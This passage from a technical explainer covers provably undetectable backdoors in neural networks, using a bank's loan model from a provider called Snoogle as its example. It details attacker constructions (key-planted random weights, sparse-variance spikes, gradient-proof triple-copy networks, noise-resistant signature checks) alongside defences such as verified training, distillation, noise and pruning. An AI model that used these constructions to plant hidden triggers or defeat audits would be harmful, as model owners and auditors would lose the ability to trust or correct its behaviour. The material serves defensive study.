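Goldwasser and colleagues then show that any test that could tell backdoored models from clean ones could also tell pancake vectors from fair ones. Someone who receives m vectors of unknown origin can install them as the hidden layer, run the rest of the training and test the finished network. The result would identify the vectors because fair vectors produce a clean model and pancake vectors produce a backdoored one. As Collins and colleagues put it, no statistical defence can close the gap unless the hardness assumption is false.

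The protection depends entirely on the tester's limited computing power. A polynomial number of weight vectors contains enough information to reveal the layers, so a tester with unlimited time could find them by trying candidate keys one by one.

### The size of the key and what it gives away

A key that used all d input values would have a length of at least 2√d. To make the trigger smaller, the attacker generates the pancakes in only d^(1/c) dimensions, for a constant c, assigns these dimensions to randomly chosen input positions, and fills the other positions of each weight vector with fair Gaussian numbers. The key then has at most d^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length of 2d^(1/2c).

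For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, c = 2 gives a key that changes about 388 of them and has a length of about 39. With c = 3, the key changes only about 53 values and has a length of about 15, but the lattice problem that protects it also has only about 53 dimensions, which makes it far easier to attack. The theorem allows any constant c because it concerns what happens as d grows. At a fixed image size, the attacker has to accept less security to get a smaller trigger.

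A single triggered input and its original are enough to reveal the key. The attacker can then no longer plausibly deny planting the backdoor, because the bank can compute the inner product of the key with every weight vector and see that all the results are close to half-integers. For 1,000 fairly sampled weight vectors, the chance that every inner product falls within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 10^−1699.

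The feature formula also suggests how an outsider can do better than the key holder, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Adding 1 to a single input value shifts each cosine's angle by 2π times a standard Gaussian number, which is typically roughly a full turn. The new features have almost no relation to the old ones, so the answer should be about as likely to flip as to stay the same. An outsider who tries a few such changes would probably find one that flips the answer. Each change has length 1, whereas the key is always longer than 2. The method works equally well on a clean model.

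### Random ReLU networks

The second construction in the 2022 paper uses a network of ReLU hidden units, each of which outputs ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest algorithm again draws fair Gaussian weights gᵢ, and it uses the training data to set a threshold τ. The network averages the outputs of all m units and returns +1 if the average exceeds τ.

The attacker draws the weights from

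N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction except that of a secret vector v, where the variance is 1 + θ. The vector v has length 1 and few non-zero entries. To activate the backdoor, the key holder submits x + λv for a suitable number λ. The inner products with the weights then vary more widely, and because ReLU discards the negative ones, wider variation means a higher average. The backdoor works in one direction only, turning −1 into +1.

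For inputs of length 1, the average output is about 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 2 and the input is roughly at right angles to v, the variance of the inner products rises from 1 to 9 and the average output triples to about 1.20.

Much of this increase comes from making the input longer. An outsider who adds a vector of length 2 in another direction at right angles to x gets an average of about 0.89, which also exceeds any threshold near 0.40. The client can isolate the key's effect by first rescaling every input to length 1. The outsider's average then falls back to 0.40, while the key holder's remains higher, at about 0.54.

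Hiding v relies on the presumed hardness of the sparse PCA problem, which is to tell pure Gaussian noise from Gaussian noise with slightly more variance along one hidden sparse direction. That hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose each pair of nodes in an n-node graph is connected with probability 1/2, and someone may then have secretly chosen k nodes and connected them all to one another. Under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm can tell whether this has happened if k grows more slowly than √n. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* has since applied the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers.

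This gives weaker protection than the lattice problem does. A simple test adds up the squares of all the hidden-layer weights. For a clean model, the total averages md with a standard deviation of √(2md). The backdoor's extra variance raises the average by θm, or θ√(m/2d) standard deviations. Goldwasser and colleagues state their result for m proportional to d, constant θ, and a key with at most about √d non-zero entries. With m = d = 10,000 and θ = 1, the test has an advantage of about 0.28. Very sparse keys are even easier to find. If the key v has ten equal non-zero entries, the weights at each of those ten positions have a variance of 1.1, which is seven standard errors above the clean model's value.

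The attacker can avoid these two tests by using far fewer hidden units than input values and a key that is not too sparse. With m = 100, d = 10,000 and θ = 1, the advantage of the sum-of-squares test drops to about 0.03. This advantage shrinks only in proportion to √(m/d), so it is not negligible, and an auditor with a few thousand models from the same provider could detect the tampering. Planted clique has the same limitation, since counting edges gives an advantage of roughly k²/n. Goldwasser and colleagues present the ReLU construction as a demonstration of the general idea and did not try to optimise it.

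### Keys that clean models also contain

Both 2022 constructions have a single hidden layer, and a tester with unlimited computing power could detect both. Bogdanov and colleagues, in work presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, removed both limits for deep networks that meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the n input values by an m × n matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n. Training leaves A unchanged.
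- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that the distance between two outputs stays within fixed multiples of the distance between the corresponding inputs, both above and below.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel intensities from 0 to 255.

The key is a random vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker constructs A so that Az is almost zero. For each row, the attacker draws a fair Gaussian vector g, chooses a tiny random target t, and uses

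a = g − ((⟨g, z⟩ − t)/n) · z

instead of g. Since ⟨z, z⟩ = n, the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ is exactly t. The correction is small. A fair value of ⟨g, z⟩ is typically around √n, so each weight moves by about 1/√n, or 0.01 when n is 10,000.

The tampering can stay hidden even from an unlimited tester because a clean matrix also has vectors like z. There are 2^n vectors with entries ±1, so some will bring all m inner products close to zero by chance. The best vectors bring them to around √n · 2^(−n/m), and Bogdanov and colleagues choose targets of about that size. A dishonest trainer therefore differs from an honest one mainly in knowing such a vector.

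The match is not perfect, because the procedure is more likely to produce matrices that have many such vectors. If A has N(A) of them, the attacker produces A with a probability density proportional to N(A) times the fair density. Most of the proof shows that N(A) varies little between matrices, which keeps the total variation distance close to √(m/n). The remaining trace is the opposite of the one in the ReLU network. The attacker removes nearly all of each row's component along z, so the sum of the squared weights is about m less than the expected mn.

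The attacker must also draw a new z for each model. If z were fixed, anyone who knew it could multiply it by A and check whether the result was suspiciously small.

### Changes that the model ignores

Here the key holder can make a large change to the input that leaves the output almost the same, whereas in the earlier constructions a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. The first layer maps x + z to Ax + Az, which is nearly Ax, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers as they would for x. Pairs like x and x + z are called invariance-based adversarial examples. For an image, z changes each pixel by one intensity level, and the key holder can add a multiple of z to make the difference larger.

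This could do harm in a system that compares images or documents by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes to represent content. Such a system would treat an altered image as identical to the original. But the key holder has limited control, because the alteration must follow the random pattern z. Turning a chosen refusal into an approval requires a different kind of backdoor.

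Unlike the 2022 paper, this one proves that outsiders cannot do what the key holder does. Suppose an efficient algorithm could find, without the key, two different inputs, x₁ and x₂, with almost equal outputs. The later layers cannot bring distant points close together, so Ax₁ and Ax₂ would also be almost equal. The difference x₁ − x₂ would then be a non-zero vector of small whole numbers that A maps almost to zero. An efficient way to find such vectors for a random Gaussian matrix could be used to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard.

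Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the distance that the key holder can guarantee for every input. A strength above 1 means that the key holder can guarantee closer outputs than an efficient outsider can find. The proven strength grows like 2^(n/m) but falls with each layer. Many networks apply leaky ReLU between layers, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, and each such layer can reduce the proven strength a hundredfold. With n = 10,000, m = 100 and five layers that otherwise preserve distances, the formula gives about 10^17, ignoring constant factors.

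The second condition excludes many common networks. Ordinary ReLU turns all negative numbers into 0, so it maps distinct inputs to the same output. A classifier with ten categories has to compress its data again before the output, which also creates collisions that anyone might find. The theorem therefore suits embedding models better than the bank's loan classifier.

A trainer can also use the key z legitimately, as evidence of having trained the model. A verifier needs only two queries, one on the all-zero input and one on z, to check that the outputs nearly match. This reveals z, so the trainer can use it as evidence only once, unless they use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

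### Preliminary experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. The network's fixed first layer compresses 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network was still useful despite its restrictions. In their example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

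The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but the theorem guarantees little for a network of this size. The ratio m/n is about 0.33, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which would allow a very successful tester. The factor 2^(n/m) is only about 8, too small to prove a strength above 1. The researchers left the exact total variation distance for future work.

They also tested whether known algorithms could match the key in a single layer with n = 100. The table compares the length of Az for the planted key with the shortest length that any of three algorithms found.

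| m | Planted key | Best of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.13 |

The key did better by a factor of about 200 million to 400 million. A fourth algorithm, LLL, is a standard method for finding short lattice vectors and can recover the key if Az is extremely small. In trials with n up to 50, it failed unless the attacker made Az too small.

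These planted keys produce far smaller relative values than a clean matrix would by chance. For m = 10 and n = 100, chance alone produces values down to about 2^−10, or 0.001. A tester with unlimited time could therefore search for the key and, on finding it, conclude that someone had planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect the planted key, but they have not proved it. The rows of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test for a Gaussian distribution, but this is weak evidence because the test examines the spread of the values and does not look for a hidden vector.

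### Verified training and certified randomness

Since these attacks depend on controlling the random numbers, a client can try to take that control away. In verified training, the provider delivers the model with a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The client can check the proof with much less computation than training takes. But a provider who plants a Fourier backdoor does run the agreed algorithm, so the proof must also cover the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove it sampled them correctly, or several servers could generate them together.

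The joint method is called coin-flipping. Each server picks random bits and commits to them, as if sealing them in an envelope. Once all have committed, they reveal their bits and combine them, so that each final bit is 1 if an odd number of servers chose 1. If every server reveals its bits, a single honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before they saw its bits. A dishonest provider could restart whenever it disliked the result, but the weights would practically never match a key it chose beforehand.

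Training never changes the random layer in the networks in this section, so much of the check takes little computation. A client who supplied the random numbers can recompute that layer and compare it with the one in the delivered model. In most deep networks, training overwrites the initial weights, so the client needs a proof of the entire training run to connect the final weights to the agreed starting point.

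Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Vafa, Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, call the approach heavyweight cryptography and say it needs practical work to become efficient for models as large as today's. For a client with private training data, they suggest secure two-party computation, in which the client and the provider train the model together without revealing their inputs to each other. This forces the provider to follow the agreed procedure but does not stop a party from feeding in false data.

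A more basic problem arises when the client also relies on the provider for expertise. Verification checks whether the provider did what the client specified, but a bank without experts wouldn't know what to specify. Snoogle would choose the architecture, the data and the training algorithm, and could prove truthfully that it had followed its own procedure, even if that procedure included a signature check or poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it for future work. A client who downloads a finished model is no better protected, because the provider drew the random numbers before the client was involved.

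## What undetectability implies for a defender who purifies blindly

A bank that downloads a finished model cannot check how Snoogle trained it, but it can still purify the model. It might retrain some of the weights, add noise to them, or train a new network on the model's answers. Undetectability limits what the bank can find out about the purified model, but it does not determine whether the backdoor still works.

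### No efficient test of success

Call the purifier P. The argument has three premises:

- Clean models h and backdoored models ĥ are white-box indistinguishable.
- P runs in polynomial time.
- P uses nothing that depends on the backdoor key, such as a triggered input that somebody has intercepted.

It follows that the purified models P(h) and P(ĥ) are also indistinguishable. Suppose some efficient test T could tell them apart. Anyone could then test an unpurified model by running P on it and passing the result to T. This combined procedure would also be efficient, and its advantage would be

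|Pr[T(P(h)) = 1] − Pr[T(P(ĥ)) = 1]|.

By the first premise, this number is negligible. The same reasoning applies if T is also given the original model and every intermediate version, because a tester can produce all of these by running P. The bank therefore learns nothing useful from how far the weights moved or how the accuracy changed during purification.

If the models are close in total variation distance, the conclusion holds even for purifiers and tests with unlimited computing power, because applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot move them further apart (the data processing inequality). Bogdanov and colleagues use this inequality to extend their result from the first layer to the whole trained network. Their bound of roughly √(m/n) is not negligible, so a test of the purified model may still have a small advantage.

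If the purifier P only queries the model, black-box undetectability is enough for the argument. T may read every weight of the purified model, because P and T together still learn about the original only through queries. The argument does not cover a purifier that reads the weights of a model with a signature backdoor, because the signature check is visible in those weights.

Suppose the bank wants a test that flags models whose backdoor has survived purification, and accepts false alarms on 1% of purified clean models. The test will then flag about 1% of purified backdoored models too, whether or not the key still works on them. If the purifier does nothing, every backdoor survives and the test misses about 99% of them.

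Only someone who can make triggered inputs can measure the attack success rate, the share of such inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Researchers can report it because they plant the backdoors themselves. The bank could also plant a backdoor, purify the model and then test whether its key still works. This would show how well the purifier removes a kind of backdoor the bank knows how to build, but Snoogle may have used one that is harder to remove.

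### When to stop

Most purifiers have a setting for strength, such as the number of training steps or the amount of noise. Any efficient rule for choosing that setting will produce practically the same settings for clean and backdoored models. If the rule typically stops fine-tuning clean models after 100 steps, it will do the same for backdoored ones, and a backdoor that takes 1,000 steps to disable will remain.

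The bank can test accuracy on its own records to learn how much purification the model can tolerate, but this test doesn't show how much is needed to remove a backdoor. The bank has to work that out by analyzing the purification method, or else purify as strongly as accuracy allows without knowing whether that is enough.

### Undetectable does not mean irremovable

A purifier P that throws the model away and trains a new one removes every backdoor, while one that does nothing removes none. In both cases P(h) and P(ĥ) are indistinguishable, so their indistinguishability doesn't show whether P removed the backdoor.

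The key holder can tell ĥ from h by trying a trigger. This test still works after the purifier that does nothing, but not after the one that trains a new model. A proof of removal therefore has to show that even the key holder gains nothing from the key.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the purified model with a canonical distribution of clean models, which the defender fixes independently of the suspect model. Suppose that, for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, the purifier's output is within total variation distance δ of the canonical distribution. The key holder's chance of changing a given answer is then at most δ higher than on a canonical model. A bank that would trust a canonical model can therefore trust the purified one without testing it for backdoors. The paper likens this guarantee to differential privacy, under which a published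 result would be almost the same without any one person's data.

The proof relies on the suspect model's accuracy, which the bank can check on a modest sample. It also needs an assumption about how the correct answers depend on the inputs, but Snoogle does not control that relationship. In a 2026 guest lecture at MIT, Neekon Vafa concluded that an accurate model can support guarantees for every input even if somebody has maliciously tampered with it.

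### Copying the answers into a new network

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the answers of an existing one, the teacher. This is enough to remove the signature backdoor if the student starts from fresh random weights, the bank only queries the teacher, and none of the bank's data contains a valid signature.

If the bank ran the same distillation twice with the same random numbers, once with the clean model h as the teacher and once with ĥ, the two runs would be identical until it queried an input on which h and ĥ differ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can find such an input without the signing key, except with negligible probability. Both runs therefore produce students with identical weights, except with negligible probability, and the signing key is no more useful against that student than an unrelated random number. If each query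 has at most a 2^−100 chance of containing a valid signature, ten million queries have at most about an 8 × 10^−24 chance of including one.

This conclusion follows directly from the 2022 theorem, although Goldwasser and colleagues use the same observation to make the opposite point. They argue that gradient descent on the existing weights tends to leave the signature check intact because post-processing only involves inputs without valid signatures. A student model with new weights starts without that check.

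Distillation removes the parity checksum in the same way, with no cryptographic assumption, as long as the number of queries is far below 2^n. It also works against the obfuscated classifier of Kalavasis and colleagues, because no efficient procedure can find an input that activates the backdoor. Such a procedure would distinguish the live circuit from the dead one, where activating inputs almost never exist, and the security of the pseudorandom generator rules this out. A defender can therefore use ordinary queries to remove a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, even with all the weights.

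### Where distillation falls short

The argument shows only that the student matches the model the bank would have got by distilling h. If h treats some ordinary applications unfairly, the student may learn to do so too.

Starting from the suspect weights would also break the argument. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) describes NAD, which fine-tunes a backdoored encoder on a little clean data to make the teacher and uses the original backdoored encoder as the student. A mechanism that clean inputs never activate can remain in such a student. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 15.27% after distillation, with rates of about 6%, 24% and 52% for particular encoders. These backdoors had no cryptographic protection, so the figures do not contradict the argument above.

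Research on unlearning offers some evidence that starting from fresh weights helps. Developers who train a model to lose an ability often find that it relearns the ability quickly, which suggests that the weights still hold traces of it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this by removing Korean from some models and multiplication and division from others. Students that started from random weights and learned from the treated model also lacked the removed abilities, but they relearned them much more slowly than the treated model did. This fits the idea that distillation passes on a teacher's behavior more readily than abilities that remain in its weights but don't show in its behavior, though the experiments did not involve backdoors.

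Triggered inputs could also get into the bank's data. If the bank distils on last year's applications, some may come from customers who bought Snoogle's service, and the teacher will give the attacker's answers to those. Even then, the student may not acquire the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that any training procedure that installs a trigger rule through labels alone is also a way to learn that rule from examples. The student therefore cannot acquire a rule from the teacher's labels if no efficient procedure can learn it.

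However, a signature check may not be such a rule. Unforgeability makes valid signatures hard to produce, but in some schemes anyone can compute the verification key from a few signatures. The bank would be safer using only applications submitted before Snoogle delivered the model.

The main practical drawback of distillation is that training the student takes roughly as much computation as training a new model of the same size. Its main benefit is therefore that it reduces the need for labelled data. A bank with 10,000 labelled applications and a million unlabelled ones can use the suspect model as the teacher to label the million, but a bank that already has enough labelled data gains little from querying it.

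The argument also does not extend to backdoors in the training randomness, because it relies on a clean original that agrees with the backdoored model on every input the bank can find, and a backdoored Fourier network has no such original. The network's answer at x + bk, where bk is the backdoor key, is the opposite of its answer at x, and this pattern is part of the function that the student imitates. A student that matched the teacher closely over a wide enough range of inputs would reproduce the pattern, while one that matched it only on realistic loan applications might not, but the theorem does not guarantee either outcome.

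### When clean models have the same weakness

The statistical backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues raises a different problem, because honestly trained models contain the same kind of exploitable inputs. A clean m × n first-layer matrix A also has vectors z that make Az almost zero, and the attacker has the advantage of knowing one.

A defender can aim to make the attacker's vector no more useful than one an outsider could find efficiently. Eliminating all such vectors is not a reasonable goal, because even a clean model would fail that standard.

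Retraining the later layers does not remove the backdoor. If those layers stretch distances by a factor of at most β, the outputs for x and x + z differ by at most β‖Az‖. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the planted ‖Az‖ is around 8 × 10^−28, ignoring constant factors. Even if β were a million, the outputs would differ by less than 10^−21.

Changing A does affect the key. If the bank adds a matrix E of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

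(A + E)z = Az + Ez ≈ Ez,

and Ez has a typical length of σ√(nm). Changing a single input value by 1, which anyone can do, moves the first layer's output by about √m. The two are equal when σ = 1/√n. In the example, σ is then 0.01, about 1% of the size of a typical weight, and both changes move the output by about 10. For ordinary inputs, this noise changes the first layer's output by only about 1%, and the bank can measure any loss of accuracy.

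An outsider can do slightly better than the key at keeping the output change small relative to the input change. Adding z changes the input by a length of 100 and moves the output by 0.1 per unit of input change, compared with 10 for the single-value change. The outsider can solve (A + E)x = 0 in real numbers and round the solution to whole numbers. If the entries of x are typically around 40, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the rounding moves the output by about 290 for an input change of about 4,000, or 0.07 per unit.

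This calculation applies to any z that the attacker fixed before the bank drew the noise, so the bank does not need to know z or test whether it still works. An attacker who sees the new matrix might still be able to use z to search for a better vector. Replacing A with a completely fresh matrix would remove that possibility, because the replacement would be independent of everything the attacker knew. But the later layers would no longer fit it, and retraining them would take most of the work of building the network.

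Noise also disables the key when a trainer planted it to prove ownership of the model. A bank that purifies every model it downloads will erase these marks of ownership along with any backdoors.

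## What fine-tuning, noise and pruning do to these backdoors

Distillation replaces the suspect weights with new ones. A bank that wants to do less work can instead alter the existing weights by training a little further on its own data, adding random noise, deleting or rounding some weights, or replacing a layer. The effect on a backdoor depends on how the attacker built it.

### Gradient descent on a check that never fires

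Fine-tuning usually means more gradient descent. At each step, the bank calculates the slope of the loss, a number that summarises the model's errors, with respect to each weight, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. By the chain rule, this slope is a sum of products, one for each path from the weight to the output. If every path runs through a unit whose slope is zero, every product is zero and the weight does not move.

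Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature check made of many small local tests that feed one large AND. Suppose there are 1,000 tests, and the final unit is a ReLU that outputs max(0, p − 999.5), where p is the number of tests passed. If an ordinary application passes 600, the ReLU's input is −399.5 and its output is 0. The output would still be 0 if any weight in the check changed slightly, so fine-tuning leaves those weights alone. It also doesn't change the weight that carries the output to the switch, because that weight's gradient is proportional to the output. The rest of the model learns normally, so the bank sees the training loss fall as expected while the check stays as Snoogle built it.

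The argument assumes that the bank's data contain no valid signatures. If the data include signed applications from Snoogle's customers, labelled with the actual loan outcomes, the final ReLU is active on those applications and gradient descent can start to remove the signature check.

It also assumes a unit with a flat region. Eggen and colleagues note that modern networks increasingly use leaky ReLU and similar functions, partly because ordinary ReLU units can get stuck at zero and stop learning. Leaky ReLU has a slope of 0.01 for negative numbers, so some gradient reaches the check. The final unit would also output about −4 on the ordinary application above, which could distort the model's answer. An attacker can cancel this leak with a second leaky unit, but gradient descent then pushes the two units' weights in opposite directions, so they no longer cancel exactly.

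### Three copies and a majority vote

Goldwasser and colleagues show that gradient descent can be made to leave all of a network's weights unchanged, not just those in the backdoor's check. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss function ℓ if ∇ℓ(w) = 0, meaning that the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero. They prove that any network N can be converted in linear time into a network N′ that computes the same function and is persistent for every loss. If N has depth d, N′ has depth d + 1 and a size proportional to that of N.

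The construction places three copies of N side by side, all reading the same input. Their outputs v₁, v₂ and v₃ are each 0 or 1. A new output unit takes the majority by returning 1 exactly when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

The proof considers what happens when a single weight changes and all the others stay fixed.

- If the weight belongs to one of the copies, only that copy's output can change, and the other two outvote it.
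- If the weight belongs to the output unit, the three copies still agree, so the sum was 0 or 3 before the change. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 3 gives the same answers as 3/2. Any one of the three coefficients can also move from 1 to any value above −1/2, because the other two votes still contribute 2.

Changing any one weight by less than 3/2 in the output unit, or by any amount in a copy, therefore leaves the function unchanged, so all the partial derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is zero too, and the bank's gradient descent never changes any weight. Momentum and adaptive step sizes do not help, since they only average and rescale zero gradients. Estimating the slopes numerically from such changes also gives zero.

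An attacker can apply this conversion to a network that already contains a signature check. Fine-tuning can then no longer change either the check or the model beside it. The conversion makes the network larger, so one with a million weights grows to about three million.

### How far the theorem reaches

Much of the persistence comes from the threshold units that the proof uses. The output of such a unit jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and has zero slope everywhere else. In ordinary logic, an input can fall exactly on the threshold. For example, the AND gate in the 2022 paper fires when x + y ≥ 2, so when both inputs are 1, the slightest reduction in either weight switches it off. The three copies handle these cases.

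The theorem does not cover the common practice of replacing a threshold unit's jump with a smooth curve when computing gradients. The three identical copies would then receive identical gradients and change together, so the majority vote would give no protection.

The vote offers only limited protection against other changes that affect many weights at once. If noise independently makes each of the three copies wrong on a given input with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore reduces an error probability of 0.1 to 0.028 but leaves one of 0.5 unchanged.

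"Every loss" also covers only losses that depend on the weights solely through the network's outputs. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step regardless of its effect on the outputs. If the bank shrinks the weights but not the thresholds, the 1,000-test unit described above can never fire once its weights have shrunk by more than 0.05%. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, that takes about 50 steps. An attacker who expects weight decay can make the unit count failed tests and fire when there are none, because shrinking the weights leaves a count of zero unchanged.

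A fully persistent network is also easy to notice. The bank would find that fine-tuning had not improved the loss or changed any of the weights. It could discover this from the gradient on a single batch of data. Snoogle would do better to freeze only the check and let the rest of the model learn.

### Persistence in backdoors hidden in the weights

Anyone who reads the weights can see the persistent signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can persist. They suggested aiming for a backdoor that an attacker plants in the random initial weights and that survives all later training.

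The Fourier backdoor survives a common kind of fine-tuning, retraining only the output layer, because the trigger works with any output weights. The bank can weaken the backdoor slightly by adding a constant c to the weighted sum S. The trigger then turns S + c into −S + c, which has the opposite sign only if S is larger than c in absolute value. Inputs near the decision boundary therefore stop flipping, but a large constant would reduce accuracy.

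Fine-tuning the first layer may disrupt the backdoor, depending on how the weights change. If a step changes a weight vector gᵢ by Δ, it shifts the inner product ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ by ⟨Δ, bk⟩, where bk is the backdoor key. A shift of 1/4 adds a quarter turn to the cosine's angle, and the triggered feature then has no fixed relation to the original. With 10,000 input values, a key of length 20 and a Δ whose direction is unrelated to the key, a typical shift reaches 1/4 when Δ has length 1.25, about 1.25% of the length of gᵢ. But gradient descent moves gᵢ only along combinations of the training inputs. If those inputs are zero wherever the key is non-zero, as might happen at the black edges of a set of photographs, the inner product does not shift. No theorem shows which case is typical, and Collins and colleagues, who implemented the backdoor, did not evaluate whether it survives further training.

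The statistically undetectable backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues comes closest to having both properties. Their theorem holds however the later layers are trained, as long as none of them ends up stretching some directions far more than others. If each of four later weight matrices stretches some directions ten times as much as others, the proven strength of the backdoor falls by a factor of 10,000, but an exponentially strong backdoor remains strong after that loss. However, this backdoor makes distant inputs look alike and does not flip decisions.

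Unfreezing the first layer quickly weakens the backdoor. As with random noise, in a network with 10,000 input values, an update that is unrelated to the key and about 1% of the layer's size makes using the key no more effective than changing a single input value by 1. Smaller updates leave the key holder some advantage, but far less than before.

No later paper seems to have proved that a backdoor that flips the decisions of a naturally trained model can be both undetectable and persistent. In theory, the obfuscated circuits of Kalavasis and colleagues can be used to combine the two properties. Suppose inputs are already bits, and honest firms convert their obfuscated circuits into threshold units and then triple them. An attacker who does the same gets a persistent network, and the backdoor stays undetectable because the conversion is public and efficient. But this requires honest firms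 to deliver models that no customer can fine-tune, which makes the result even more artificial than the obfuscation theorem it builds on.

### Noise in the Fourier network

Random noise has an advantage over fine-tuning for the bank, because its effect on the key does not depend on the data. Suppose the bank adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every first-layer weight. Writing εᵢ for the noise in unit i, the inner product for a triggered input becomes

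⟨gᵢ + εᵢ, x + bk⟩ = ⟨gᵢ + εᵢ, x⟩ + kᵢ + 1/2 + eᵢ + ⟨εᵢ, bk⟩,

where kᵢ is a whole number and eᵢ a tiny error, as before. The new term ⟨εᵢ, bk⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖bk‖, so the trigger now adds a different random turn to each cosine. Averaging a cosine over a Gaussian number of turns with standard deviation s multiplies it by exp(−2π²s²). For inputs roughly at right angles to the key, the reversed part of each feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

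exp(−2π²σ²‖bk‖²).

With d = 10,000 and c = 2, the key has length 2d^(1/4) = 20. Noise with σ = 0.1, about a tenth of a typical weight, leaves a factor of about e^−79, or 5 × 10^−35.

The triggered input's features become almost unrelated to the original ones, so the model answers almost at random instead of returning to the right answer. Any other change of the same length to the input would have this effect, with or without a backdoor, so the key no longer gives its holder an advantage.

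Collins and colleagues write out the density of the pancake weights in closed form, and it leads to the stronger conclusion that, after noise, the total variation distance between a pancake vector and a fair one is at most about exp(−2π²σ²‖bk‖²/(1 + σ²)), or 10^−34 in this example. For 10,000 hidden units, the distance is at most about 10^−30. If the bank also discards the old output weights and fits new ones, the same bound applies to the new classifier by the data processing inequality, so the key alone is practically useless even to someone with unlimited computing power.

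The trouble is that noise also affects ordinary inputs. By the same calculation, the part of each original feature that survives at a clean input x is

exp(−2π²σ²‖x‖²).

The table compares the two factors for a key of length 20.

| Noise σ | Share of the flip that remains | Share of a clean feature that remains, ‖x‖ = 1 | Share of a clean feature that remains, ‖x‖ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
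| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 3 × 10^−9 |
| 0.03 | 0.0008 | 0.98 | 7 × 10^−78 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10^−35 | 0.82 | Below 10^−857 |

For inputs of length 1, noise with σ = 0.03 practically eliminates the flip and barely harms the model. However, a key of length 20 is twenty times as long as such an input, so the change would almost certainly be noticed. For inputs of length 100, the key is a more plausible size, but any noise strong enough to disable it also breaks the model by destroying the features that the old output weights depend on.

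The bank can recover by refitting the output weights, because the noised weights are still good random features, only about 0.5% larger than before when σ = 0.1. But training this kind of network only involves fitting the output weights, so the repair takes about as much computation as retraining, and the bank might as well draw a new first layer.

An attacker who expects noise might want a shorter key, but cannot make the key in this construction both resistant to noise and well hidden. A key with k non-zero entries has a squared length of 4k, so noise multiplies the flip by exp(−8π²σ²k). With 20 non-zero entries, noise at σ = 0.1 leaves about 10^−7 of the flip, and the lattice problem that hides the key has only 20 dimensions, which offers little security.

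### Noise in the other constructions

The random ReLU backdoor withstands noise much better because it relies on a broad difference in variance. Adding noise to its weights, which have extra variance θ in a secret direction v, gives the distribution

N(0, (1 + σ²)I + θvvᵀ).

Adding noise to the weights and then rescaling them to their usual size reduces the extra variance from θ to θ/(1 + σ²). If θ = 1, noise with σ = 0.1 reduces it to 0.99. Noise as large as the weights only halves it, and reducing it to a tenth requires noise three times as large as the weights.

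In the earlier example, where the client rescales every input to length 1, the trigger raised the network's average output from 0.40 to about 0.54. With noise, the triggered average, in rescaled units, falls to about 0.53 at σ = 0.1 and about 0.47 at σ = 1. Whether 0.47 is high enough depends on the threshold. Eggen and colleagues, who planted a related variance spike in image classifiers, also found that noise did not neutralise it without making the model unusable.

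A signature check can be fragile or sturdy, depending on how the attacker builds it. The unit described earlier adds up 1,000 test results and compares the total with 999.5, so a valid signature, which passes every test, exceeds the threshold by only 0.5. If each of the unit's weights is 1 and the bank adds noise with σ = 0.1 to each weight, the total for a valid signature has a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the unit has a 44% chance of rejecting it.

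To counter the noise, the attacker can simply multiply a threshold unit's weights and threshold by 1,000. This changes none of the unit's answers but makes the noise 1,000 times smaller relative to the weights. If the bank scales its noise to the size of each weight, the attacker can instead replace a unit with the average of 100 parallel copies, which makes the noise ten times smaller. The lattice-based signature check in the 2022 paper also tolerates some error because it accepts equations that hold only approximately. Noise may therefore ruin the honest model before it disables a well-built check, and there is no general proof that noise removes signature backdoors.

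### Pruning and rounding

Pruning sets some weights to zero or deletes whole units. Eggen and colleagues describe a version called fine-pruning, which removes the parts of a network that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. Fine-pruning works well against the simplest signature check. The check's final unit outputs 0 on all the bank's data, so deleting it disables the backdoor without changing any answer on those data.

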